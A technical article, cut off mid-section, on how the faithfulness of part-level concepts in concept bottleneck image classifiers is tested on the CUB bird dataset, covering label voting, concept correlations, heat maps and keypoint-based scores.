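# Concept bottleneck models with part-level concepts: how faithfulness is tested and where it fails

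## What a concept bottleneck model promises about parts

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an image for named properties, called concepts, such as "white throat" or "long beak". It then predicts the class, such as a species of bird, from those scores alone. Both of these examples are part-level concepts, because each describes a single part of the object. The scores form a "bottleneck" because any information the class prediction takes from the image has to pass through them. An ordinary neural network gets from pixels to species through many unnamed intermediate numbers, so a user who suspects a mistake has little to inspect. With a concept bottleneck model, the user can look up the score for "white throat", compare it with the bird in the photograph, and overwrite it if it is wrong.

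Classifiers built on named attributes existed by 2009 for faces and for animals, but end-to-end networks, which learn to predict the class directly from pixels, soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks and found that the loss in accuracy could be small. They tested it on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds. Research on part-level concepts has mostly continued to use bird photographs.

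### From pixels to a species

Write $x$ for the image. The concept predictor $g$ turns it into $k$ numbers, one per concept, and the label predictor $f$ turns those numbers into a class:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

To build $g$, Koh and colleagues took an existing image network, resized one of its layers to $k$ neurons, and added a training penalty for any neuron whose output differed from its concept label. That label is a 0 or a 1 for the whole image, so the penalty doesn't depend on where in the image the throat is. For the birds, $f$ was a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species. The model predicts the species with the highest sum.

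For each concept, $g$ outputs a logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, maps the logit to a number between 0 and 1 that can be treated as the probability that the concept is present. A model with soft scores passes this probability (or the logit itself) to the label predictor, while a model with hard scores first rounds it to 0 or 1, usually at a threshold of 0.5. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) calls these versions Fuzzy and Boolean, respectively. Soft scores preserve degrees of confidence, but a label predictor can learn to treat 0.81 and 0.88 differently even though both mean "present". This is one route for leakage, in which the scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts express.

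An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Take a photograph of a white-throated sparrow, which resembles the white-crowned sparrow but differs from it at the throat. Suppose a model has three concepts and scores "striped crown" at 0.95 and "orange beak" at 0.30. For "white throat" it produces a logit of −2, hence a score of 0.12, which is wrong. Let the weights for white throat, striped crown and orange beak be 4, 1 and −2 for the white-throated sparrow, and −2, 1 and 3 for the white-crowned. The totals are then

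- white-throated: 4 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.83
- white-crowned: −2 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.61

and the model picks the wrong species. A user who sees the white throat sets its score to 1. The totals become 4.35 and −0.15, and the prediction flips to the right bird. Replacing a predicted score in this way is an intervention.

An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model. Koh and colleagues stress that their claims concern the model's response to that change, regardless of whether the concept causes anything in the world. On the bird data, they intervened on whole groups of related concepts, because a person who sees a throat's colour can settle "white throat", "grey throat" and "yellow throat" at once. Where the label predictor takes logits as input, a value of 1 does not mean "present", so they used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training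 data for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

### Training the two halves

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concept labels from images while $f$ learns to predict species from the true concept labels, and the two halves meet only at test time. Sequential training keeps the same $g$ but trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

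$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error on the species, $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the concept labels drop out and an ordinary network remains; as it grows without limit, joint training turns into sequential training. For the birds they chose $\lambda = 0.01$.

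| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predicted concept scores | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predicted scores, which the species task also reshapes | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training looks best here, and Koh and colleagues relied on it for accuracy. But interventions on the birds helped the independently trained model most. The percentile trick may be part of the reason, because when the researchers connected a joint model's label predictor to probabilities instead of logits, its species error rose to 22.4% and interventions worked better. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning, but that the label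 predictor trains on clean labels and then has to work with noisy scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) suggested that independent training may be the only scheme that meets all the aims of such a model, which are to show which concepts matter for a class, to predict the class from concepts alone, and to let people correct it.

### The bird photographs

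These numbers are based on the CUB-200-2011 dataset (CUB). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to annotate them. Each image has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, which the researchers based on an online tool for identifying birds. The belly colour group, for example, has 15 options. Most attributes concern the colour, pattern or shape of one particular part.

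Workers also marked the pixel position of 15 body parts in each image, including the throat, and noted whether each part was visible. The recorded position, or keypoint, is the median of five workers' clicks. Few datasets pair attributes with part locations like this, and the pairing lets a researcher check whether a throat score depends on the pixels around the throat. Because a keypoint is a single point, researchers must choose how much of the area around it to count as the throat in each test.

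The attribute labels are less reliable than the keypoints. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* how a single worker judged each image and rated the certainty of each judgment from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). The workers were not birders, so one might mark a belly as red and another might call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced these instance-level labels with class-level ones, using a majority vote within each species, and dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote. That left 112 concepts, which most later work uses.

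Caltech warns on its download page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which many image networks are first trained. Koh and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, so it may already have trained on some of the test images.

### What a score of 0.88 leaves open

Suppose the model scores "white throat" at 0.88, the throat is white, and the predicted species is correct. The score counts as correct in concept accuracy, the share of concept scores that agree with the labels. But concept accuracy doesn't show whether the explanation "white-throated sparrow, because the throat is white" describes what the model computed.

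Concept accuracy is most useful for checking whether a predicted concept value is right. Even here it only measures agreement with labels, which may be wrong for a particular photograph, and an average over 112 concepts can hide a few that are predicted badly. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. Their error of roughly 3% is well below that predictor's 10%, but it is less impressive than the same error would be with balanced labels.

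The value may also come from something other than the throat. If striped crowns and white throats occur together in the training photographs, a concept predictor can output 0.88 for a white throat based on the crown. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy when the validation images share the skew of the training images. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A standard model put the probability of a grey forehead at 86.4%, and this fell only to 82.7% when they removed the bird's head from the image. In this one image, the score depended little on the forehead being visible.

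Finally, the class prediction may not use the score as information about the throat. The label predictor's weights on "white throat" could be close to zero, or the predictor could get information about the species by another path.

These failures also compound. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a label predictor learns how to use each score from the scores it receives in training. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species as a whole, the label predictor will weight it as evidence of species. When a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, the label predictor uses the corrected score as evidence of species, so the effect on the prediction no longer reflects the person's judgment about the beak. Concept faithfulness is an umbrella term that requires a score to have the right value, rest on evidence in the named region, and be what the class prediction uses.

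### Grounding and locality

It takes two tests to tell whether a score depends on the throat. Grounding means that the score responds to evidence in the region the concept names, so the score for "white throat" should fall when the throat is hidden. Locality means that the score stays the same when anything else changes, such as when the crown is hidden or the background is swapped. Four imaginary concept predictors, again with invented numbers, show that a score can pass one test and fail the other.

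| The score depends on | Photo as taken | Throat hidden | Crown hidden | Grounding | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the throat | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| the throat and the crown | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.50 | yes | no |
| the crown | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 | no | no |
| nothing in the image | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | no | yes |

The bottom row is the reason to run both tests. A score that never moves has perfect locality and is worthless.

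In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) formalize the idea. For concept $j$ and image $x$, they define a local region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$, a minimal set of input features (here, pixels) that suffices to predict the concept completely. A concept predictor respects locality if it uses only features in that set. They distinguish locality, which concerns changes to the image outside the region, from leakage, which concerns information about the class in the concept scores.

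There is a fair case for letting a concept predictor use evidence from outside the region. A birder who sees a white-throated sparrow with a branch across its throat will say that the throat is white, and will nearly always be right. But a score inferred this way is circular as an explanation, because the model classifies the bird as a white-throated sparrow on the basis of its white throat, having scored the throat as white because the bird looked like that sparrow. Raman and colleagues grant that cues from outside the region can make a concept predictor more accurate, but object that they blur the line between concept and class. Their objection seems right for a model whose main appeal is its explanations.

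Some uses of context are harder to dismiss as errors. White feathers in shade look grey, and the surrounding plumage helps to tell shaded white from true grey. On a strict reading of the formal definition, the pixels of that plumage would belong to the local region, but a test that draws a circle around the throat keypoint may count them as outside it. A small response to the surroundings is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a large response to the tail. The throat itself can also show more than its label records. Saralajew and colleagues note that an image model may pick up graded visual evidence that a yes-or-no annotation misses, so a score that carries more information than the label is not necessarily wrong.

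Tests of grounding and locality make sense mainly for part-level concepts. CUB also includes the size and overall shape of the bird, which don't belong to any one part. Raman and colleagues treat the whole image as the local region for such global concepts, so every concept predictor automatically satisfies locality for them. Size is an even harder case, because a small bird near the camera can fill as much of the frame as a large one far away, and the best clue to its size may be the leaf next to it.

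### Variants of the model

Later designs change what passes through the bottleneck or where the labels come from. The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gives each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes the label predictor a mixture weighted by the predicted probability. At a probability of 0.1, the mixture is one tenth "present" and nine tenths "absent". An intervention that sets the probability to 1 replaces the mixture with the "present" vector. The user sees one number per concept while the label predictor receives a vector, so it is harder to tell whether the class prediction uses the score.

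A photograph can leave a concept ambiguous. To account for this, *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors and derives its class uncertainty from its concept uncertainty. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that on CUB, the concept uncertainty rises when something obscures the relevant part of the image, as one would hope of a grounded concept.

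*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trains a CBM without human concept labels. The method uses GPT-3, a language model, to list the features that identify each class, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to supply the training signal for each concept. Because no person has labeled whether the bird's throat is white, even checking whether 0.88 is the right value for these models requires a standard from outside the training data.

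## How training labels reward guessing a part from the species

The majority vote that cleaned up the bird labels also changed what they describe. A worker who marked a photograph "white throat" was judging the throat in that photograph. After the vote, the label describes white-throated sparrows in general, so every photograph of the species carries it, even one in which a branch covers the throat.

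### One list of labels per species

Koh and colleagues assign concept labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", all crows get that label. The photographs in CUB then have at most 200 different lists of concept labels, one for each species. A network can therefore match the labels without examining any part, by recognising the species from whatever cues work best and outputting the list stored for that species. Saralajew and colleagues compare this to a lookup table and note that a model that always gets the species right would reach 100% concept accuracy this way.

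Guessing parts from the species gives mostly correct labels even when species recognition is imperfect, because a model usually confuses species that look alike and share most of their labels. Suppose the wrong species differs from the right one in 15 of the 112 concepts, a figure invented for illustration. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network has a species error of 17.5%, so a lookup table that converts its predicted species into concept labels would have a concept error of 0.175 × 15/112, or about 2.3%. That is lower than the 3.1% to 3.4% of their concept bottleneck models.

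The training penalty pushes a network towards such a table, although nobody intends it. For the sparrow with the branch across its throat, the label for "white throat" is 1. The usual penalty for a score $\hat{c}$ on a present concept is $-\ln \hat{c}$. A predictor that finds no evidence about the throat and outputs 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, while one that infers the species from the striped crown and outputs 0.95 incurs a penalty of 0.05. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues used that record only when they simulated interventions at test time, so nothing in training indicated that the throat was hidden.

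Koh and colleagues had a reasonable defence of the vote, since the workers' answers were noisy and birds of one species mostly share their attributes. They noted exceptions for hidden parts and for differences between sexes and ages. Researchers still use the voted labels six years later, for example in the experiments of *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). That paper also uses Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Its 85 attributes have only ever been labelled by class, so researchers have no per-image labels to show what the class labels miss.

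### How far the labels stray from the photographs

The workers' original answers for each CUB photograph are still available, so Saralajew and colleagues could compare them directly with the species-level labels. The worker's answer matched the species' label for the concept in about 82% of all photograph-concept pairs. With 112 concepts per photograph, the other 18% is roughly 20 mismatched concepts per photograph.

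Discarding doubtful answers barely helped. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only answers that the worker had rated "definite", about 55% of the pairs remained and agreement rose to 84%. They conclude that the mismatch is structural and doesn't come from low-confidence labels. That goes a little too far, because workers rated their own certainty, so the filter keeps the answer of someone who confidently calls a rufous belly red.

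In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw the concept in the photograph but the species label marks it absent. In the rest, the species label marks the concept present but the worker did not record it.

Hidden parts mostly produce the second kind. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which the legs are not visible, but the species label still includes a leg colour. Agreement is lowest for concepts that are hard to see, such as tail attributes. But hidden parts can't explain the larger group, in which the worker recorded something that the vote discarded.

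Differences within a species explain some of that group. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the black tern. Most of its photographs in CUB show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. The vote labels every black tern as having black underparts. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on these labels tends to score the white birds' underparts as black, and that this wrong score leads it to the right species. If the model scores the underparts as white, it can predict the wrong species. An intervention on one of these birds lowers the species error only when the person enters "black", which is false for the bird in the photograph.

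Noise among the workers accounts for more of the disagreements. One worker marked body and tail concepts for a photograph that shows only the bird's head. Noise can also keep every colour below the 50% threshold. If 40% of the workers who see a species call its belly red, 35% call it rufous and 25% call it brown, the species gets no belly colour, and every worker's answer counts as a disagreement. How often this happens in CUB is unclear, but it would push disagreements in the direction that the audit found.

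The voted labels also teach the label predictor to rely on concept values for parts that the photograph does not show. When Koh and colleagues simulated interventions, they set the score to 0 for any concept whose part was not visible, whatever the species label was. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model already had every concept right, so interventions should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error kept rising as they intervened on more concepts, to more than seven times its starting value. The training label for a black tern includes black wings even when the wing is out of view, so a 0 for "black wing" counts as evidence against the species.

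### A concept accuracy that is too high

Standard models reach a concept accuracy of about 95% on the voted labels, but a predictor that reported exactly what the worker saw in each photograph would reach only 82%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including concepts that the photograph does not show.

They also trained a CBM and a CEM on each kind of label and tested every model on both kinds.

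| Trained on | Tested on | CBM concept accuracy | CEM concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| species labels | species labels | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| species labels | per-image labels | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| per-image labels | per-image labels | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| per-image labels | species labels | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The second row fits the lookup explanation well. A model that recognised every species and output that species' list would score about 82% on the per-image labels, and the trained models score 81%.

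In the last row, models trained only on the workers' individual answers agreed better with the vote than with the kind of labels they had trained on. One explanation is that workers' random mistakes average out over thousands of training images, much as they do in the vote. If so, part of the 18% disagreement is worker error, and a predictor that read each photograph correctly would agree with the vote when a worker was mistaken and score above 82%. But these models may also be relying on the species, which would be the same shortcut again. The numbers can't separate the two explanations.

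So the 82% that Saralajew and colleagues treat as the accuracy limit for a predictor that reports only what it sees is too low. The true limit must still be below 100%, because the species label does not match what the photograph shows for hidden parts and for birds like the white-bellied terns. It is unknown whether a model with 95% accuracy is above or below that limit. A model can therefore reach high concept accuracy on voted labels whether it inspects the parts carefully or not at all, and a gain of a point or two is little evidence either way.

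Accuracy can also hide poor performance on concepts that are rarely present, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) recommends the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for them instead. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 50%. In the audit, models trained and tested on species labels had AUCs of about 90%. Models trained and tested on per-image labels had AUCs of 64% (CBM) and 67% (CEM), even though their accuracy was 80%. Either the workers' answers are too noisy to predict or the models never learned to recognize many of the concepts.

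### What the annotated concepts can support

If the class prediction rests on the concepts, the concepts must carry enough information to tell 200 species apart. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' actual answers for each photograph, 112 values of present or absent, without the image. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy on the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell sharply when they masked all but the most certain answers, because masking removes information along with noise.

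Shin and colleagues replaced all 112 of a CUB model's predicted concept scores with the correct class-level labels, and the species error dropped to 0%. The vote that produces these labels gives each species a list that identifies it. In synthetic data, where they controlled how much concepts varied within a class, more variation left more error even after they corrected every concept.

When trained on voted labels, the CBMs and CEMs in the audit named the species correctly in 73% and 77% of photographs, about twice the 37.5% that the workers' answers support. It is therefore doubtful that the recorded concepts alone produce the accuracy. The gap doesn't prove that the models use an improper shortcut, because graded visual evidence that a yes-or-no label misses may legitimately help to identify the species. The workers' mistakes also lower the 37.5% figure, and the classifiers had only about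 24 training photographs per species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the centre of an approximate reference range, and I see no reason to read it more strictly.

### Guessing one concept from another

A network that can't identify the species may still guess a part from the other parts. Raman and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which cherries are the only fruit. "Red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, so a network has no way to learn which is which. The 2025 journal version of their paper states the idea as a theorem.

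Let $c_j$ be the true value, 0 or 1, of the concept that the model has to predict, and suppose that the model already predicts certain other concepts perfectly. Call a triplet $(q, i, r)$ a clue. It means "if known concept $i$ has the value $r$, answer $q$ for concept $j$", where $q$ and $r$ are each 0 or 1. Suppose there are $s$ different clues and that each satisfies

$$P[c_j = q \mid c_i = r] \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad P[c_i = r] \ge \beta.$$

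Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of cases in which a clue misleads when it applies, and $\beta$ is the smallest share of images to which a clue applies. The theorem states that some predictor $\hat{c}_j$, using only the known concepts, has an error of at most

$$P[\hat{c}_j \ne c_j] \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs this predictor, which goes through the clues in order, gives the answer of the first one that applies, and answers "absent" if none does. The term $\alpha$ covers the images on which a clue misleads, and $(1-\beta)^s$ covers those on which no clue applies. With five clues that each apply to half of the images and mislead 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.08. The predictor would be right about 92% of the time without using the part in question.

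But the proof relies on an assumption that the theorem does not state. Raman and colleagues get $(1-\beta)^s$ by multiplying the probabilities that each clue fails to apply, which is valid only if the known concepts vary independently. Suppose the five known concepts always occur together. All five clues then apply to the same half of the images and none to the other half. If concept $j$ is a coin toss in that other half, even the best predictor errs on 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 27.5% of images, far above the theorem's bound of 8%. The proof also assumes that a clue is no more likely to mislead when the earlier clues did not apply.

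The bound holds if the clues are independent, but this example then becomes trivial. If one clue pointed to "present" and another to "absent", and each applied to half of the images, both would apply to a quarter of the images, and one of them would be wrong on each of those. But each clue may be wrong on only 5% of its half, or 2.5% of all images, so together they can be wrong on at most 5% of all images. All five clues must therefore point to the same answer, and a predictor that always gives that answer meets the 8% bound without using any clue.

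A simpler claim makes the same point as the theorem without assuming independence. If a single known concept agrees with concept $j$ at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, both when $j$ is present and when it is absent, then copying the known concept's value gives an error of at most $\alpha$. Concepts for neighbouring parts of a bird can come close to this. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, had already measured which CUB concepts occur together, such as blue foreheads with blue crowns and yellow bellies with yellow breasts. They found 119 pairs of concepts with a correlation above 0.6, where 1 means the two always occur together.

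They also checked whether trained networks use these correlations. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on test photographs where both concepts were present or both were absent with accuracy on photographs where only one was present. For strongly correlated pairs, accuracy was lower when only one was present, as expected if the network was using one concept to predict the other. When they removed the bird's bill from one photograph, the network still confidently predicted concepts about the bill. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three concepts they showed.

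Because real photographs mix many correlations, Heidemann and colleagues then generated images of simple 3D shapes and controlled how often two shapes appeared together. One pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball). As they raised the correlation, a network's accuracy on the torus stayed high, but its accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or lower with less training data. After training at a correlation of 1, the network was tested on images where the shapes varied independently. It got the torus right in 99.5% of them and the icosphere in 43.1%. It had apparently learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. The problem did not show up on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlation as the training images.

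To counter this, they gave more weight during training to images that contain only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%, still short of what a network achieves on uncorrelated data. Raman and colleagues similarly found that more varied combinations of concepts in training made concept scores steadier. Both approaches need images that break the correlation, and the majority vote relabels some of those in CUB to fit it. If most birds of a species have a blue crown and a blue forehead, the vote gives both labels to every bird of that species, including those with only a blue crown.

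## Testing where a concept score comes from with heat maps and keypoints

Training on the voted labels can reward a network for scoring "white throat" from the crown or from the species, but that doesn't prove that a trained network does so. Researchers first tested this with saliency maps, also called heat maps, which give each pixel of a photograph a number for how much it contributed to a score. If a concept predictor is grounded, its map for "white throat" should have its highest values at the throat.

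Margeloiu and colleagues drew heat maps for CUB models with three methods. Their main one, Integrated Gradients, starts from an image of random noise and blends it into the photograph step by step. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and it assigns each pixel its total over all steps. For "wing pattern", the highlighted pixels covered the whole bird in both a jointly trained model and an independently trained one. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg.

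The researchers conclude in the abstract, based on maps like these, that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Their evidence is a few photographs for each concept, with no count of how often the maps miss. They also write that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks. If so, the maps can't support the abstract's conclusion.

### Checking the maps against known answers

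Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured the mismatch in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the concept score and passes it back through the network to the pixels. At each layer it splits a neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, so the total stays the same. The maps again covered most of the bird, and the eyes were the most common hot spot. On one photograph of a wren, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had similar maps although they describe different parts.

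For each concept, they then measured the distance from the map's peak to the keypoint of the named part. With LRP, this distance averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. That is better than chance, since two random points in such an image are about 156 pixels apart on average. But a random point is only about 114 pixels from the centre on average, so a map that always peaked at the centre would do nearly as well as LRP. It could possibly do better, since photographers tend to put the bird near the middle.

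These results could reflect a flaw in the maps as easily as one in the models. Testing the maps on a model that very probably uses the right region helps separate the two. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on synthetic images of three playing cards, where each concept is the presence of a particular card. The labels were accurate and the cards appeared in many combinations. They measured the share of the three cards' positive relevance that fell on the card the concept names. An even spread would give 33%, and most concepts reached 70% to 80%. A network with the same architecture but no concept training spread its relevance over all three cards.

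They then gave each type of poker hand one fixed set of cards, much as the majority vote gives each species one list of attributes, so the two and the four of hearts now always appeared together. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most maps no longer fell on the right card. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the few exceptions.

So LRP maps can highlight the right object when a model uses it, and they change when the labels stop separating one object from another. This makes it more likely that the diffuse bird maps reflect the models rather than a limitation of LRP. But playing cards are separate objects with sharp edges, while a bird's throat is a few pixels from its beak, so LRP may not be able to distinguish parts of a bird even if it can distinguish cards.

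### How a Grad-CAM map is made

Integrated Gradients and LRP trace a score back to the pixels. Grad-CAM, the best-known of a coarser family of methods, traces it only to the network's last feature map, a small grid computed from the image. A ResNet, a common type of image network, turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to a visual pattern the network has learned.

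The method has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the last feature map. Write $z_{uvd}$ for the value of channel $d$ in the cell at row $u$ and column $v$.
2. Compute how much the concept's logit $\ell$ would rise if each of these values rose slightly. Average the results over all cells to get one weight $\alpha_d$ for each channel.
3. In each cell, multiply the channel values by their weights and add them up. Replace a negative total with zero.
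4. Stretch the grid to the size of the photograph.

For a grid of $H \times W$ cells, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\alpha_d = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{uvd}}, \qquad m_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_d \alpha_d\, z_{uvd}\Big).$$

In a standard CBM this arithmetic matches what the model does. The network averages each channel over the whole grid, and the concept predictor's last layer takes a weighted sum of the averages:

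$$\ell = b + \sum_d w_d \cdot \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} z_{uvd} = b + \sum_{u,v}\Big(\sum_d \frac{w_d}{HW}\, z_{uvd}\Big).$$

The gradient of $\ell$ with respect to $z_{uvd}$ is $w_d/HW$ in every cell, so $\alpha_d = w_d/HW$. The bracket on the right is therefore the Grad-CAM value of the cell before step 3 removes the negatives. These values add up to the logit minus the constant $b$, so each one is its cell's exact contribution to the score.

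The match depends on the gradient being the same everywhere. When it varies from cell to cell, the averaging in step 2 can highlight places the model did not use, as *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) shows. HiResCAM instead multiplies each value by its own gradient. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, the paper proves that the resulting map reflects the locations the model used. For a standard CBM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map.

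### The concept trustworthiness score

A few heat maps can't show how often a model's concept scores come from the wrong place, so Huang and colleagues turned the comparison of heat maps with keypoints into a benchmark, the concept trustworthiness score. They adapted it from a test for prototype networks that Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. These networks classify an image by comparing its regions with learned feature vectors, called prototypes.

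The benchmark covers only concepts that belong to a part. The researchers crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, so that all birds are about equally large. For each concept and each photograph that contains it, they compute a localization map, stretch it to the size of the image and find its peak. They draw a box of 90 × 90 pixels around the peak and check whether the annotated part lies inside. The score averages these checks over photographs and then over concepts:

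$$h_c = \frac{\text{photographs with concept } c \text{ whose box holds the part}}{\text{all photographs with concept } c}, \qquad S = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_C}{C},$$

where $h_c$ is the hit rate of concept $c$ and $C$ is the number of concepts.

In an invented example, a photograph of a white-throated sparrow is 224 pixels wide and high, and the model produces a 7 × 7 map for "white throat". The highest cell is third from the left in the second row, so the peak lies about 80 pixels across and 48 down. The box around the peak runs from 35 to 125 across and from 3 to 93 down. The throat keypoint, at 110 across and 70 down, is inside the box, so this is a hit. In a second photograph, the map peaks on the belly, at 112 across and 144 down, and the box starts 99 pixels down. The throat keypoint is 80 pixels down, above the box, so this is a miss. If no other photograph contains a white throat,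 the concept scores 1/2. If "orange beak" has four photographs and one hit, it scores 1/4, and the model's score, the mean over both concepts, is 37.5%.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to several kinds of CBM on eight backbones, the pretrained image networks the models are built on. The table gives the scores of three kinds, in percent, next to the standard model's species accuracy. A hard CBM uses hard scores. A post-hoc CBM starts from an already trained network, represents each concept as a direction in that network's feature space, and scores an image by how far the image's features point in that direction.

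| Backbone | Standard CBM | Hard CBM | Post-hoc CBM | Species accuracy, standard CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 34.1 | 77.2 |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 36.9 | 79.1 |
| ResNet152 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 40.1 | 79.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 46.4 | 78.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 40.5 | 80.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 78.3 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 79.6 |
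| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 81.5 |

The first five backbones are convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The last three are vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. The two DeiT models do this across the whole image from the first layer, while Swin-S starts with small windows. High species accuracy does not rule out a low trustworthiness score, since the standard CBM on Swin-S has the highest accuracy in its column and the lowest trustworthiness score.

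Huang and colleagues read the standard model's scores as evidence that most of its concepts are untrustworthy. But the score is an average of hit rates, so it doesn't measure how many concepts are untrustworthy. A score of 22.6 could mean that a quarter of the concepts are nearly always right, or that every concept is right in about a quarter of its photographs.

### What a random box would score

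The scores mean little without knowing what a randomly placed box would score. That depends on the image size, which the benchmark's description omits. The images were probably 224 pixels on each side, because the supplement to the 2023 version of the earlier paper by Huang and colleagues treats the output of DeiT transformers as a 14 × 14 grid, and these transformers use patches 16 pixels wide.

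A box contains a keypoint when its centre falls in the 90 × 90 pixel square centred on the keypoint. That square covers 8,100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so a box centred on a random pixel has a 16.1% chance of containing the keypoint. The chance is lower for keypoints near the edge, where part of the square falls outside the image, and averages 13% if keypoints are equally likely to be anywhere.

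By this standard, standard CBMs on convolutional backbones do a little better than chance, and those on transformers do no better than chance. Even this comparison favours the models, because a map that only locates the bird already beats a random pixel. If the bird fills half of the crop, a box centred on a random point of the bird contains a given keypoint up to 32% of the time. The standard models' scores would then be compatible with peaks scattered over the bird, which fits the diffuse maps in the earlier studies. The post-hoc CBMs on convolutional backbones score 34.1% to 46.4%, above both baselines.

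### A stricter distance: PCK

Percentage of Correct Keypoints (PCK) replaces the box with a circle. It is the share of peaks that fall within a chosen distance of the right keypoint:

$$\mathrm{PCK}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left\{\frac{\lVert p_i - k_i\rVert}{L} < \alpha\right\}.$$

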